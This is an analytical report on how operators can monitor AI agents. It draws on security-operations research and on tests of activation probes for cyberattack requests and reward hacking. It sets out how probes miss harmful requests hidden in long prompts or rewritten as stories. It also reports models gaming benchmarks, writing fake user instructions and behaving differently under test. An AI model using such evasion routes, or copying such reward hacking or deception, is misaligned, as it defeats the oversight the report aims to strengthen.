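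The card numbers did not begin to leave Target's network until December 2, so for about two days Target could have prevented their theft by acting on an alert it already had. The thieves updated their software twice that night, which set off more alerts. Target's executives testified that they did not know about the theft until the Justice Department contacted them on December 12.

There is little evidence that alert fatigue explains the Target case, though people often cite it as an example. The committee's staff wrote only that Target's employees might have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", and gave no figure for how many alerts the team received. Kokulu and colleagues say that the main SOC failed to act "for unknown reasons".

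Lack of context would explain the failure at least as well, since the alert's only name for the software was the generic "malware.binary". The people who read the alert may also have lacked authority, since it isn't publicly known whether they were allowed to disconnect a server during the busiest shopping weeks of the year.

Other SOCs provide clearer examples of people who couldn't act. An analyst at an outsourced SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team could notify customers but had no authority to shut anything down. A manager told Kokulu and colleagues about a device that detected a huge number of incidents but blocked none, because nobody had approved the money to connect it differently. Moosmann's participants, by contrast, had only six cases and still struggled to put the facts together.

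A company can often use its own records to tell whether analysts are tired, lack context or lack authority. Tired analysts leave alerts unopened or close them within seconds, and they should do better when there are fewer alerts. Analysts who lack context keep alerts open for a long time and send questions to other teams. When analysts lack authority, their notes record a correct diagnosis and then a long wait for somebody to approve the response. Reducing the number of alerts would do little for these analysts.

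### What an operator can check about a model

Moosmann's reviewers could mark an explanation wrong because the SOC had a record of the true cause. One suspicious scan, for example, came from a machine that the company's database listed as a scanner. Attackers also leave traces that a second analyst can examine.

Much of this carries over to AI agents. Logs can show that an agent deleted 400 accounts, and the user can confirm whether they asked for it. But an operator may also need to know why the agent did it, and there might be no record of that. For example, readers of the same transcript disagreed about why OpenAI's model had written fake user instructions.

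Security analysts sometimes have to judge motives too. If an employee copies the customer list a week before resigning, an investigator can read their emails and interview them. An investigator can also ask a model why it did something, but the answer comes from the same model and may be wrong or incomplete in the same way as the transcript.

This makes it harder for operators to learn from experience. A SOC analyst who dismisses a real attack may find out when the damage appears, but an operator who wrongly dismisses an alert about deception might never find out, and could repeat the mistake for years. For the same reason, researchers could calculate a figure like Moosmann's 83% for judgements about a model's intent only in test cases where they had built in the misbehaviour themselves.

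The response also differs. A security team can usually delete an intruder's software without interrupting anyone else's work. A misbehaving agent is often the one doing the useful work, so stopping it interrupts that work, and an operator who is unsure of the agent's motives has to decide whether the interruption is justified.

Unlike investigators of human suspects, investigators of AI models can put a model back into the same situation a hundred times and change one detail each time. If the agent deletes accounts only when its instructions mention a deadline, that is useful evidence about the cause. However, the model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and a client may not be able to recreate everything the agent saw.

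An operator's notes should therefore record why the agent acted separately from what it did and whether anyone had permitted it, and operators should be able to enter "unknown" as the reason. Otherwise they will be tempted to write down a guess, such as "the model was confused", which a later reader could easily mistake for a finding.

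## Trials of AI systems that triage alerts

Security analysts spend much of their time looking things up and writing reports, and companies have tried for years to pass this work to AI. The companies' experience is probably the best guide to how much AI could take over the work of running a model monitor.

### Nine field studies out of 87

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey from May 2026, sorts 87 core studies into three tiers by how realistic their tests were. These tiers are unrelated to the tiers of SOC analysts. Tier 1 has only 9 studies, which used alerts from a real SOC or tested a tool in live use. Tier 2 has 65, which used public datasets or detailed simulations. Tier 3 has 13, which had limited or artificial data, or no measurements at all.

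Six of the nine studies are peer-reviewed tests of a system, and two are weaker evidence from a vendor or a preprint. The last measured a SOC's alerts rather than testing a system, and found that only about 0.01% of them came from real attacks. The survey team helped write four of the nine studies, but colleagues who had not worked on those four rated them.

One of the most impressive results comes from van Ede and colleagues, who are outside that group. Their 2022 system, DeepCASE, collects similar sequences of events into sets so that an analyst can judge a whole set at once. It cut analysts' workload by about 90% and almost never underestimated a risk. But it is of little use until analysts have labelled some sets, and an attacker might be able to confuse it by inserting extra events. Ban, who co-wrote the survey, reported with colleagues in 2021 that their system caught 99.6% of highly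 critical alerts at one organisation, with a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Their 2023 system cut false positives by 53%, but they didn't check whether it kept working over time.

Many alert filters learn from decisions that analysts have made. A client that has just installed a monitor for its AI agents has few such decisions, and it may not know which of them were right.

Results on public datasets often look even better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms among 135 alerts. But 55 of those alerts were real attacks, compared with about one in 10,000 in the SOC above. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) had language models investigate an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", using logs from a public dataset. The models reached the right verdict much more often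 when they could search the logs step by step. But a test like this can't show whether a model would realise that a particular company sells drop tables.

### Microsoft's trials

Microsoft ran the best-known trial of an AI assistant for security staff on its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave half of the participants access to Security Copilot, which is built on a language model. All participants had to summarise an incident, analyse a script, write an incident report and work through a response. According to the survey, Copilot made the trial's 149 novices about 26% faster.

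Security Copilot's effect on accuracy is less clear. The survey gives the gain as 7%, Microsoft's marketing material as 35%, and Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* as 44%. The 7% may come from a separate trial with 147 security professionals, which Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes. The participants also knew whether they had Copilot, and most of the tasks come after triage, when somebody has already decided that an incident deserves attention.

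*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a later Microsoft trial of an AI agent that sorts emails that employees have reported as phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money. Each of 167 security analysts judged 25 real emails. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it called phishing at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

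The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted errors by reversing verdicts and adding plausible reasons. Each queue had one phishing email marked as harmless and one harmless email marked as phishing.

With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute, assuming the agent makes no errors. Microsoft internally measured the agent's precision and recall at about 80%, which lowers the figure to 5.0 times, or to 3.1 times if 20% of the reported emails are phishing instead of about 12%. Roughly four-fifths of the gain comes from a rule Bono applied afterwards in his calculations, under which the software closes every email the agent labels harmless without an analyst reading it.

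That rule limits how much phishing the team can catch. An agent with 80% recall sends analysts 80 of every 100 phishing emails. Analysts confirmed 88% of the phishing emails they saw, so the team would catch about 70. Analysts without the agent caught 79 of every 100. Bono found no statistically significant difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss of this size.

In the trial itself, analysts read the whole queue, including the emails that the agent had called harmless. Their error rates show how much they relied on its verdicts:

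| Email | Agent's verdict | Errors by analysts who saw the verdict | Errors by analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Right | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Right | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Wrong (planted) | 54% | 48% |
| Phishing | Wrong (planted) | 46% | 17% |

Over a whole queue, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts raised about three false alarms each, compared with seven for those without the agent. Both groups missed an average of about 0.9 of the five phishing emails. But among analysts who saw the verdicts, about half of the misses were on the one email that the agent also got wrong, compared with a fifth among those who didn't. The agent made analysts more accurate overall but less useful as a check on the agent. A company that relies on human reviewers to catch its triage system's mistakes could easily overlook this, because the reviewers' total score would go up.

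### An AI assistant in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts used an AI agent on live alerts. Two of the researchers worked in a university's security operations center (SOC) for 14 months and built an agent that investigates an alert and drafts the report. It can search the SOC's systems but can't change anything in them. In the last four months, other analysts could choose to use the agent, and the researchers examined 108 alerts on which six analysts used it.

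The analysts reused the agent's text in 91% of their final reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. On seven alerts, the agent concluded there was an attack and the analyst concluded there wasn't. The researchers considered one of these a clear mistake by the agent and the other six matters of judgement.

More often, the agent was unsure about alerts the analysts found easy. It rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the agent had no database to look it up in. An AI reviewer checking a company's agents would have the same trouble with any permission that nobody has written down.

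The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per alert, but this figure relies on their own estimates of how long the work took by hand. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the agent, so the study is better evidence of their willingness to use the agent than of its accuracy.

### What practitioners will delegate

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models. They came up with 15 uses in six categories: security engineering, detection, incident analysis, incident response, communication and knowledge.

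Most were happy to have a model write incident reports or summarise news about threats, but a majority rejected using one to detect attacks and analyse incidents. Some said an alarm system has to behave the same way every time. Others complained that general-purpose models lacked information about their organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because both involve large encrypted transfers at night.

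The interviewees' greatest fear was relying on a model too much and missing an attack. The same manager said this might happen if the model works well, somebody skips a review because it's easier, and skipping gradually becomes a habit. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. Nearly all suggested, as a safeguard, letting the model look up the organisation's own documents before it answers, but only one mentioned doing this.

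People's willingness to delegate depended partly on their job and on how serious a mistake would be. One analyst was comfortable with a model locking accounts, because an administrator can unlock them the next day. The chief security officer of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a model to triage alerts about one account logging in from two distant places in less time than it would take to travel between them.

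These are opinions, and some may be out of date, because the interviews began in January 2025 and models have improved a lot since then. Someone would still have to give a better model the information about the backups.

### Why staff adopted the tools

Practitioners can change their minds when they help to build a tool. In fieldwork for *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (April 2026), Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's SOC for six months. The students worked with the staff to build tools to find the root cause of an incident, write database searches, and track down computers that had stopped reporting to the security system.

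The first version of the search tool disrupted people's work. It was trained mostly on examples from a vendor's website, and analysts had no convenient way to give it the details of an alert, so it filled in generic or invented values. The students added a separate box for log entries, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute searches from their own work. After that, analysts used the tool more. Because it ran inside the company, they could also use it for alerts they weren't allowed to paste into ChatGPT.

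The tool for missing computers did less well. It needed automatic access to internal data to be really useful, but the company's AI governance team had not approved this by the end of the study, so analysts had to enter the data by hand.

At the university, adoption depended on whether analysts could check the results quickly. They used the agent on only three alerts in its first four weeks. After the researchers had the software attach screenshots of the pages it had looked up, the analysts used it on 105 more. The agent's text had been correct before, but a language model can invent text. This one couldn't produce images, so analysts could see at a glance that the evidence was real. Analysts were also already putting screenshots in their own reports.

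Neither study compared the tools with a control group. The results don't really contradict the interviews, because in both SOCs the AI gathered evidence and wrote drafts while people still made the final decisions.

### The case for automation

Security teams can receive too many alerts for people to decide on each one. Analysts in security operations centers (SOCs) process tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), and almost none turn out to be confirmed break-ins. If a center received 20,000 alerts a day and 0.01% were real, it would have two attacks to find. Reviewing every alert for ten minutes would take about 3,300 hours a day, or more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts.

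Even a system that removed 90% of the alerts would leave work for about 40 people a day. It would have to remove 99% to leave work for only four, and nobody would routinely read the alerts it dismissed. At this scale, the alternative to automatic triage is usually a cruder filter, such as reading only the alerts that a tool labels severe, and an AI system with a known error rate may well miss fewer attacks than such a filter. This argument does not apply to a small client whose monitor raises ten alerts a day, because a person could read all of them.

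### What happens to expertise

Automation also changes the work left for people. Suppose an analyst gets 40 alerts a day, of which 36 take 5 minutes each and 4 take half an hour each. Software that closes the 36 easy ones removes 90% of the alerts but only 60% of the work. The average review then takes 30 minutes instead of 7.5, and every remaining alert needs someone who can handle hard cases. Something similar probably happens at OpenAI, where several automated layers examine a case before a person responds.

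When AI triages alerts, junior analysts lose the easy cases. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of SOC training, describes how newcomers learn a company's tools and procedures on the job, relying heavily on written playbooks at first and less as they gain experience. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that if AI does all the basic triage and log analysis, the industry will have nowhere to train its future experts. The paper supports this prediction with studies in medicine, where relying on AI diagnoses reduced people's ability to work alone, but it has no such measurements for security staff. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed also expected skills to erode until a SOC could no longer function without its models.

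Bono's trial provides some indirect evidence that practice matters. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught more phishing emails than their seniors, by 8 or 9 percentage points, probably because they spend more of their workday sorting reported emails. If that explanation is right, an agent that takes over the sorting will also remove the practice that made them good at it.

AI may help newcomers in other ways. A recruit in Hahn and colleagues' study began investigations with the root-cause tool and thought it could help train others. A security officer in the interviews said an AI training tool had made it much faster to bring in new staff. Neither report shows whether these newcomers could tell when the AI was wrong. Some interviewees argued that only experts can reliably do this, though juniors seem to have the most to gain from the help.

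The university SOC's managers gave the agent only to analysts they considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. Juniors therefore learned to investigate alerts by hand first. This rule also seems sensible for a team that runs model monitors, as long as enough alerts remain for people to practise on. Experienced staff need practice too. *Toss If Perishable* found that people can lose their skill with a particular tool once they stop using it. Its remedy is a "Mock-SOC", in which analysts work through realistic investigations that don't depend on any one tool.

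### Checking the triage system

Somebody also has to keep the triage system up to date. *REFINE* (2026) notes that an organisation's triage criteria change over time, so a system with a fixed policy gradually makes more mistakes. If the university banned network tunnels, for example, an agent that had learned to dismiss them would ignore real violations. The person who maintains the system needs to be told about such changes and know how to test whether the system applies the new criteria.

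Whoever checks the alerts that the system dismissed should not see its verdicts first. In Bono's trial, analysts caught 83% of the planted phishing emails when they saw no verdict, but only 54% when they saw that the agent had labeled the email harmless. Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared has little benefit. That is reasonable if they also see the verdict, but since they caught 83% without it, a blind check of a small sample would probably be worthwhile.

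Junior analysts could do part of this work, which would give them back some of the routine cases. Each day they might judge 20 dismissed alerts with the verdicts hidden, including a few old cases that turned out to be real attacks, and then discuss with a senior analyst any alerts where they disagreed with the verdict. At ten minutes per alert, this would take a little over three hours a day, not counting the discussion.

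## Surveys and workshops on machine-learning monitoring

A security operations center (SOC) employs people specifically to handle alerts. Companies that run ordinary machine-learning systems, such as models that detect fraud or recommend products, often divide the equivalent work among data scientists, engineers and managers who also have other duties. Most of what researchers know about this arrangement comes from interviews, focus groups and workshops.

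### What the tools do and who has tested them

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources and found that detection and alerting are the most automated of the six stages of monitoring. When software also responds to a problem automatically, it usually takes a preset action, such as blocking an output or retraining the model, without diagnosing the cause.

There is little published evidence on how well the tools work. Of the 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring tool or method. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine report tests in live use. Only two of the 78 include a user study with practitioners, so there is almost no evidence on whether operators understand the tools' output. Vendors may test their products privately, so a tool without a published evaluation isn't necessarily bad, but clients can't learn much from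 tests they haven't seen.

The evidence is weakest for generative AI, which includes language models and agents. Naveed and colleagues found 50 sources that cover it, but only four were academic publications and 33 were the websites of monitoring tools. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, advertises that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product and that incidents are resolved 20 to 30% faster. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many failures the software missed.

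### The problems people report

The review also counts how many sources mention each of 19 problems, and how many offer something that addresses at least part of it. These are some of the counts:

| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that address part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the root cause in a system with many components | 31 | A few |
| Organisational and skill gaps | 30 | 10 |
| Trade-offs, such as coverage against cost | 19 | 9 |
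| Poor alerts and badly chosen thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Telling a real change in the data from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Results that people can't interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |

Root causes are hard to find partly because most tools monitor only part of a system. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's steps, the computers that run it all, and the product or business that uses the output. None of the 94 sources covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Someone who sees a strange output may therefore have to collect evidence from several tools, and probably from several teams.

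Teams that build products on language models have the same trouble. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on such products, at organisations ranging from fewer than five employees to more than 500. Most were clients, using another company's model through its programming interface. If a chatbot that looks things up in a company's documents gives a bad answer, the cause could be the document search, the written instructions, a setting, or the model itself. One interviewee said that a poor result might come from a combination of six components, and that finding the cause then required a separate set of tests.

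Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had difficulty turning the results of an evaluation into improvements. In the last row of the table, by contrast, only eight sources report results that people can't act on, and 30 offer some help. Many of the sources are vendors' websites, and a vendor is more likely to describe a problem its product solves than one its customers still have. The interview studies in the review mention an average of 5.5 problems each, and the tool websites 1.6. The table counts what people have written about, so it is a poor guide to how common each problem is.

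For *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) interviewed thirteen practitioners, who gave more detail about alerts. One said they would be angry to be woken at midnight about a change in the data that had not happened. Another, who had worked on an app that people used more at weekends, wondered how a monitor would distinguish an ordinary Saturday from a fault.

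Organisational and skill gaps include unclear responsibilities, teams that don't share knowledge, and staff who lack expertise. The ten sources that address these gaps mostly offer simpler dashboards, documentation and descriptions of good processes. A simpler dashboard may help a newcomer read a score, but the organisation still has to decide which team must respond to it.

### Who knows what

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. The researchers asked each group to go through real incidents and explain how people had noticed the problem and found its cause.

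In an investigation like this, the cause may be a fault in the system or a change in the world outside it. Suppose a bank's fraud model suddenly flags twice as many payments. An engineer will ask whether a data-processing job failed. Someone who knows the business will ask whether something changed outside the bank, such as a shop's sales campaign causing many unusual payments. A data scientist can measure how much the model's output has changed, but the size of the change doesn't show which explanation is right.

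The teams in the focus groups recorded measurements more consistently than the knowledge needed to interpret them. Summaries of the model's predictions came up in six of the seven sessions, and summaries of its inputs in five. Maps of how data moves between systems and written limits based on knowledge of the subject, such as a plausible range for a customer's age, each came up in only two. Some teams may have had such records without mentioning them, because Leest and colleagues asked about incidents rather than going through a checklist. If the knowledge isn't written down, an investigator has to know which colleague to ask.

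Four of the seven groups were at an early stage of monitoring, relying mainly on manual work and rarely acting on the basic measurements they kept. Leest and colleagues also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or ones built in-house. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines respondents who have no tools with those whose in-house tools may be exactly what they need.

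The 37 participants were 17 data scientists, 18 engineers of various kinds and 2 business staff, who attended the same session. Nobody took part as a subject expert, such as a fraud investigator. The study therefore describes how mainly technical staff see the division of work. The experts they describe turning to for explanations might see it differently and say, for example, that nobody ever asks them.

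Different roles also want different things from a monitor. The practitioners Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed said that data scientists care most about how well a model performs, a bank's risk managers care about fairness, and developers need to know how the model affects the business. But a participant in one of the focus groups said it was hard to attribute a change in the company's results to a change in the model, because so much else happens in between.

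People may not notice that they are measuring different things. An interviewee in *Results-Actionability Gap* called a meeting to clarify what her colleagues meant by evaluation, and found that the designers and product managers meant users' experience, while she and the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents support an answer. She said the product managers understood this measure best and her colleagues rejected it least, which doesn't mean it was the most important thing to measure.

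Users can disagree with both groups. Another interviewee watched people try a voice system that sometimes did something only roughly related to their request. The technical staff saw a bug, but a user might be delighted. The same disagreement could easily arise over an agent that does more than its user asked. A product manager may consider this helpful, while a security engineer considers it a breach of the agent's permissions. Unless they agree on a definition before anyone sets the threshold, they will repeat the argument over every alert.

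### Scores with no agreed consequence

The interviewee whose team chose groundedness then asked what they would do if the score was 0.5. The developers didn't want to answer. An AI engineer kept pushing for a plan but got only a promise to watch for trends. When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody replied. She worried that her colleagues would ignore results they didn't like.

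This team had a measure and people who could calculate it, but no agreement on who would decide what to do about a bad result. Such decisions are harder late in development. Another interviewee said that when an evaluation finds a problem at that stage, teams tend to launch anyway and promise to deal with it later, and that nobody ever invests in fixing it. A threshold is easier to agree on before launch, when withdrawing the product would cost less and no one yet knows whose work will fail the test.

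Similar worries came up at three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in April and May 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, combines comments from the workshops with a review of 87 papers. Participants repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others asked who is responsible for resolving an incident, how to spare end users from checking a system, and what to do when a monitor detects something unusual.

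Some of the problems they raised can leave a system with no monitor. For example, employees may use AI services through personal accounts, which their employer can't see, so even a company that assigns an owner to every approved system will miss these services. Vendors also release new features quickly, and someone at the client has to check whether the existing monitoring covers each one before staff start to use it.

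The workshops show which problems worried participants, but not how often those problems occur. NIST did not record the sessions, so the published quotations come from notes and are only nearly word for word. The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. At the largest workshop, which had 157 people, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI, though they could choose more than one role. Many of the comments may therefore come from people who study monitoring but don't do it every day.

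The agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies overlap. Naveed and colleagues include the NIST report, the seven focus groups and the interviews with 13 practitioners among their 94 sources. When the review and the NIST report both mention unclear ownership, they are partly drawing on the same evidence. *Results-Actionability Gap* provides more independent support, since its interviewees described the same confusion in their own words. However, they volunteered for a study of evaluation and may have had more trouble with evaluation than most.

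### The shortage of qualified staff

Participants in the NIST workshops found it difficult to hire experts and to train existing employees. One warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could have blind spots in its monitoring and be overconfident about it. Such an organisation would have nobody to point out the blind spots. Another complained that it can take months for a new employee to start. The papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed contain similar concerns that US government agencies may lack the capacity to oversee algorithms and that security teams may not know enough about AI to identify attacks on it.

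None of this shows how large the shortage is. The report has no figures for vacancies, salaries or training time, and it doesn't define "qualified". Experts in statistics, in a company's software and in fraud could each be qualified for part of the job. A company that advertises for one person with all three kinds of knowledge may mistake an unrealistic job description for a shortage of staff.

Shergadwala and colleagues chose the 13 practitioners in their 2022 study for their knowledge of monitoring, but the group had worked in the field for an average of 2.7 years, and the researchers rated only four of them as experts. A tool that checks only inputs and outputs can usually read them from logs, but some of the 13 believed that a monitoring tool would need all the software required to run the client's model. One practitioner described people who knew the formulas for F1 and AUC but expected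 a tool to calculate both equally quickly, although AUC takes much more computation because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

Mistakes like these can affect what a company buys. A manager who thinks a monitor has to run the model might reject a simple tool that would have worked, or pay for computing capacity the tool doesn't need. A manager could also make the reverse mistake with activation probes, which do need a running model. The company can avoid both mistakes without an expert on staff, but it needs to ask someone who knows the difference and isn't selling the tool.

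Automation hasn't removed the need for people so far. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise an earlier study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent about 77% of their effort on manual testing. Only 36% had proper mechanisms for evaluating their products. Microsoft has far more AI specialists than most clients, so a lack of specialists is unlikely to be the only reason for these figures. Twelve of the 19 people in the newer study began with informal tests, often called "vibe checks", trying the system and seeing whether its answers seemed right. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that these checks are a sensible response to open-ended systems and that companies should make them more systematic instead of replacing them.

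One interviewee, who was developing a creative writing assistant, ran similar instructions for different characters, read the results aloud, and marked each one in a large spreadsheet. The marks were still her own judgement, but a colleague could read the same answers and dispute a particular mark. An operator's closing notes on an agent's transcripts could let colleagues dispute individual judgements in the same way, and after a few dozen cases the notes would also be useful for training a new colleague.

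### Giving each decision an owner

Naveed and colleagues recommend that organisations decide who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts, who may change its settings, and who approves a response. If an incident involves several parts of a system, teams also need to know who is coordinating the investigation. This advice is sensible, but it is based on problems reported in the literature, not on a comparison of companies that did and didn't follow it.

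The person who keeps a monitor up to date may be the easiest owner to forget. Suppose a product manager changes a customer-service agent's instructions so that it can give refunds of up to £200 instead of £50. If nobody tells the monitor's owner, the monitor will raise a false alert for every refund between £50 and £200. The operator may then stop reading refund alerts, including those above £200. Requiring anyone who changes an agent's instructions to notify the monitor's owner would prevent this and take little effort. Naveed and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds and alerts whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the company's policies change.

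A company also has to choose between a central monitoring team and separate arrangements for each product. The practitioners Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed wanted central oversight, so that monitoring would not depend on whoever built the model. Central oversight protects the company when the builder leaves, but a central team knows less about what each agent is for. A reasonable compromise is for the central team to run the monitors while each product has a named person who can explain what its agent should be doing. Someone also needs the authority to stop the agent when that person is away.

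A company can write these names in a document and never find out whether the arrangement works. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitors with past incidents or deliberately introduced faults, and a company could test its people the same way. It could raise a realistic alert on a Friday evening, without warning the operators, and record how long the alert takes to reach someone who understands the agent's task and someone authorized to stop the agent. Hiring another data scientist probably won't help if the alert sits in a shared inbox until Monday.

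## Tests of the tools: when a score, a label or a setting misleads

A company can send every alert to the right person and still act on bad information, because the tool may be wrong. Most of the published tests come from the people who built the tools, but the tests are still useful to an operator because several describe in detail where a tool failed.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests

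Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes cover only the user's prompts, not the model's answers. None of the 3,175 training examples was very long, because training on long prompts took 22 times the resources. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so an attacker could hide a request in a huge amount of harmless code.

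To test this, the researchers inserted harmful requests into large collections of code. They also built harmless prompts in a similar way, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. In a separate test, they had another model rewrite short attack requests as stories. These are the results for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts by reading them:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
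|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Highest single token (20 heads) | 10% | 0% | 82% | 39% |
| Highest ten-token window (the selected probe) | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages over every token. If a harmful request takes up 90 tokens out of 900,000, it gets a ten-thousandth of the weight in the average. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

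One solution is to use the highest score of any single token, so that harmless text can't dilute it. But a long prompt has many more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set it off about 59% of the time. The single-token probe in the table flagged an even higher share.

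The selected probe is a compromise. It calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), where j runs over the ten tokens ending at t

Here vⱼ is the probe's score for token j, and αⱼ is the weight it gives that token. The full design has ten sets of these weights. A single odd token is less likely to trigger the probe, but a short harmful passage still stands out.

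An operator who saw only a summary figure could have missed the linear probe's failure. The researchers combined all their tests into one error rate, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as missed attacks. The linear probe's error rate on this measure was only 6.2%, even though it missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The selected probe's rate was 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.0%.

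When the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than for either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Gemini can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, however, because it never receives those prompts. Someone therefore needs to read a sample of the prompts that the probe confidently passed.

The new designs did little to catch disguised attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories and 26% of those that built up over several conversation turns. All of these rates come from test sets, and the rates on live Gemini traffic could be higher or lower.

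Probes sometimes work well on unfamiliar data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes trained on synthetic conversations worked well on varied real ones. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computation. Operators can't tell in advance whether a probe will work well on their own data, so they need to test it there.

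### What counts as reward hacking

Security experts can usually agree whether a prompt asks for help with an attack, but reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task, is harder to define. Goodfire tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs.

Those rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising that a task is an evaluation. Most people would call the first cheating, but the other two may be harmless, since a careful programmer also thinks about what the tests will check. A client that cares only about copied solutions could find a much lower rate in the same runs, and would consider many of the alerts false alarms.

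Goodfire looked for an internal signal of reward hacking using simple synthetic examples of code. It averaged the model's activations over the examples that involved hacking, did the same for those that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other:

direction = mean activation (hacking) − mean activation (no hacking)

The more closely a new activation points in this direction, the stronger the signal. To find out what the signal represented, the researchers looked for internet passages that triggered it strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests instead of being fast. Another was about a program meant to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, which cheated by hiding information in the maps.

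These passages are good evidence that the signal relates to cheating in general, not just to a quirk of the code examples. But in both cases the model was only reading about cheating, so an agent might get a high score for reviewing a colleague's code for cheats. A client could test this by including such reviews among its harmless examples.

*Rogue AI agents* raises a similar doubt about probes for risky actions by agents. The signals in that work included password changes and access permissions, so the probes may have partly detected words already in the agent's instructions. If so, they would constantly flag an agent whose job is to reset passwords.

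Goodfire reports that its probes worked well outside their training data and caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought missed. Such cases are probably the best reason to use a probe, but they are hard to verify because someone has to confirm by other means that they were real.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested classifiers on SAE features as monitors for three small models, which had been fine-tuned on data with different proportions of reward hacking. The test treated GPT-4o's judgements of the models' answers as the truth. For models that had seen some reward hacking in training, the monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, so the monitor would score lower if it caught a hack that GPT-4o missed.

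Another result from the same work is more convincing because it doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgement. The researchers set the proportion of reward hacking in the training data themselves, and the monitor's average score rose as they increased it. This shows that the average score can distinguish models trained on more reward hacking from those trained on less, but not that the score for any particular answer is correct.

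### Whether probes only postpone the hard part

An engineer can train a probe for deception from a few examples without understanding how the model deceives anyone. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that someone will still need that understanding later, to validate the probe. To measure recall, the operator needs known cases of deception, and reading the model's output may not reveal them. A researcher can instruct a model to lie and use the results as test cases, but the internal computation may be different when a model deceives people without being told to.

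Under this argument, probes are still acceptable for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, because a person can read the prompt and check the result.

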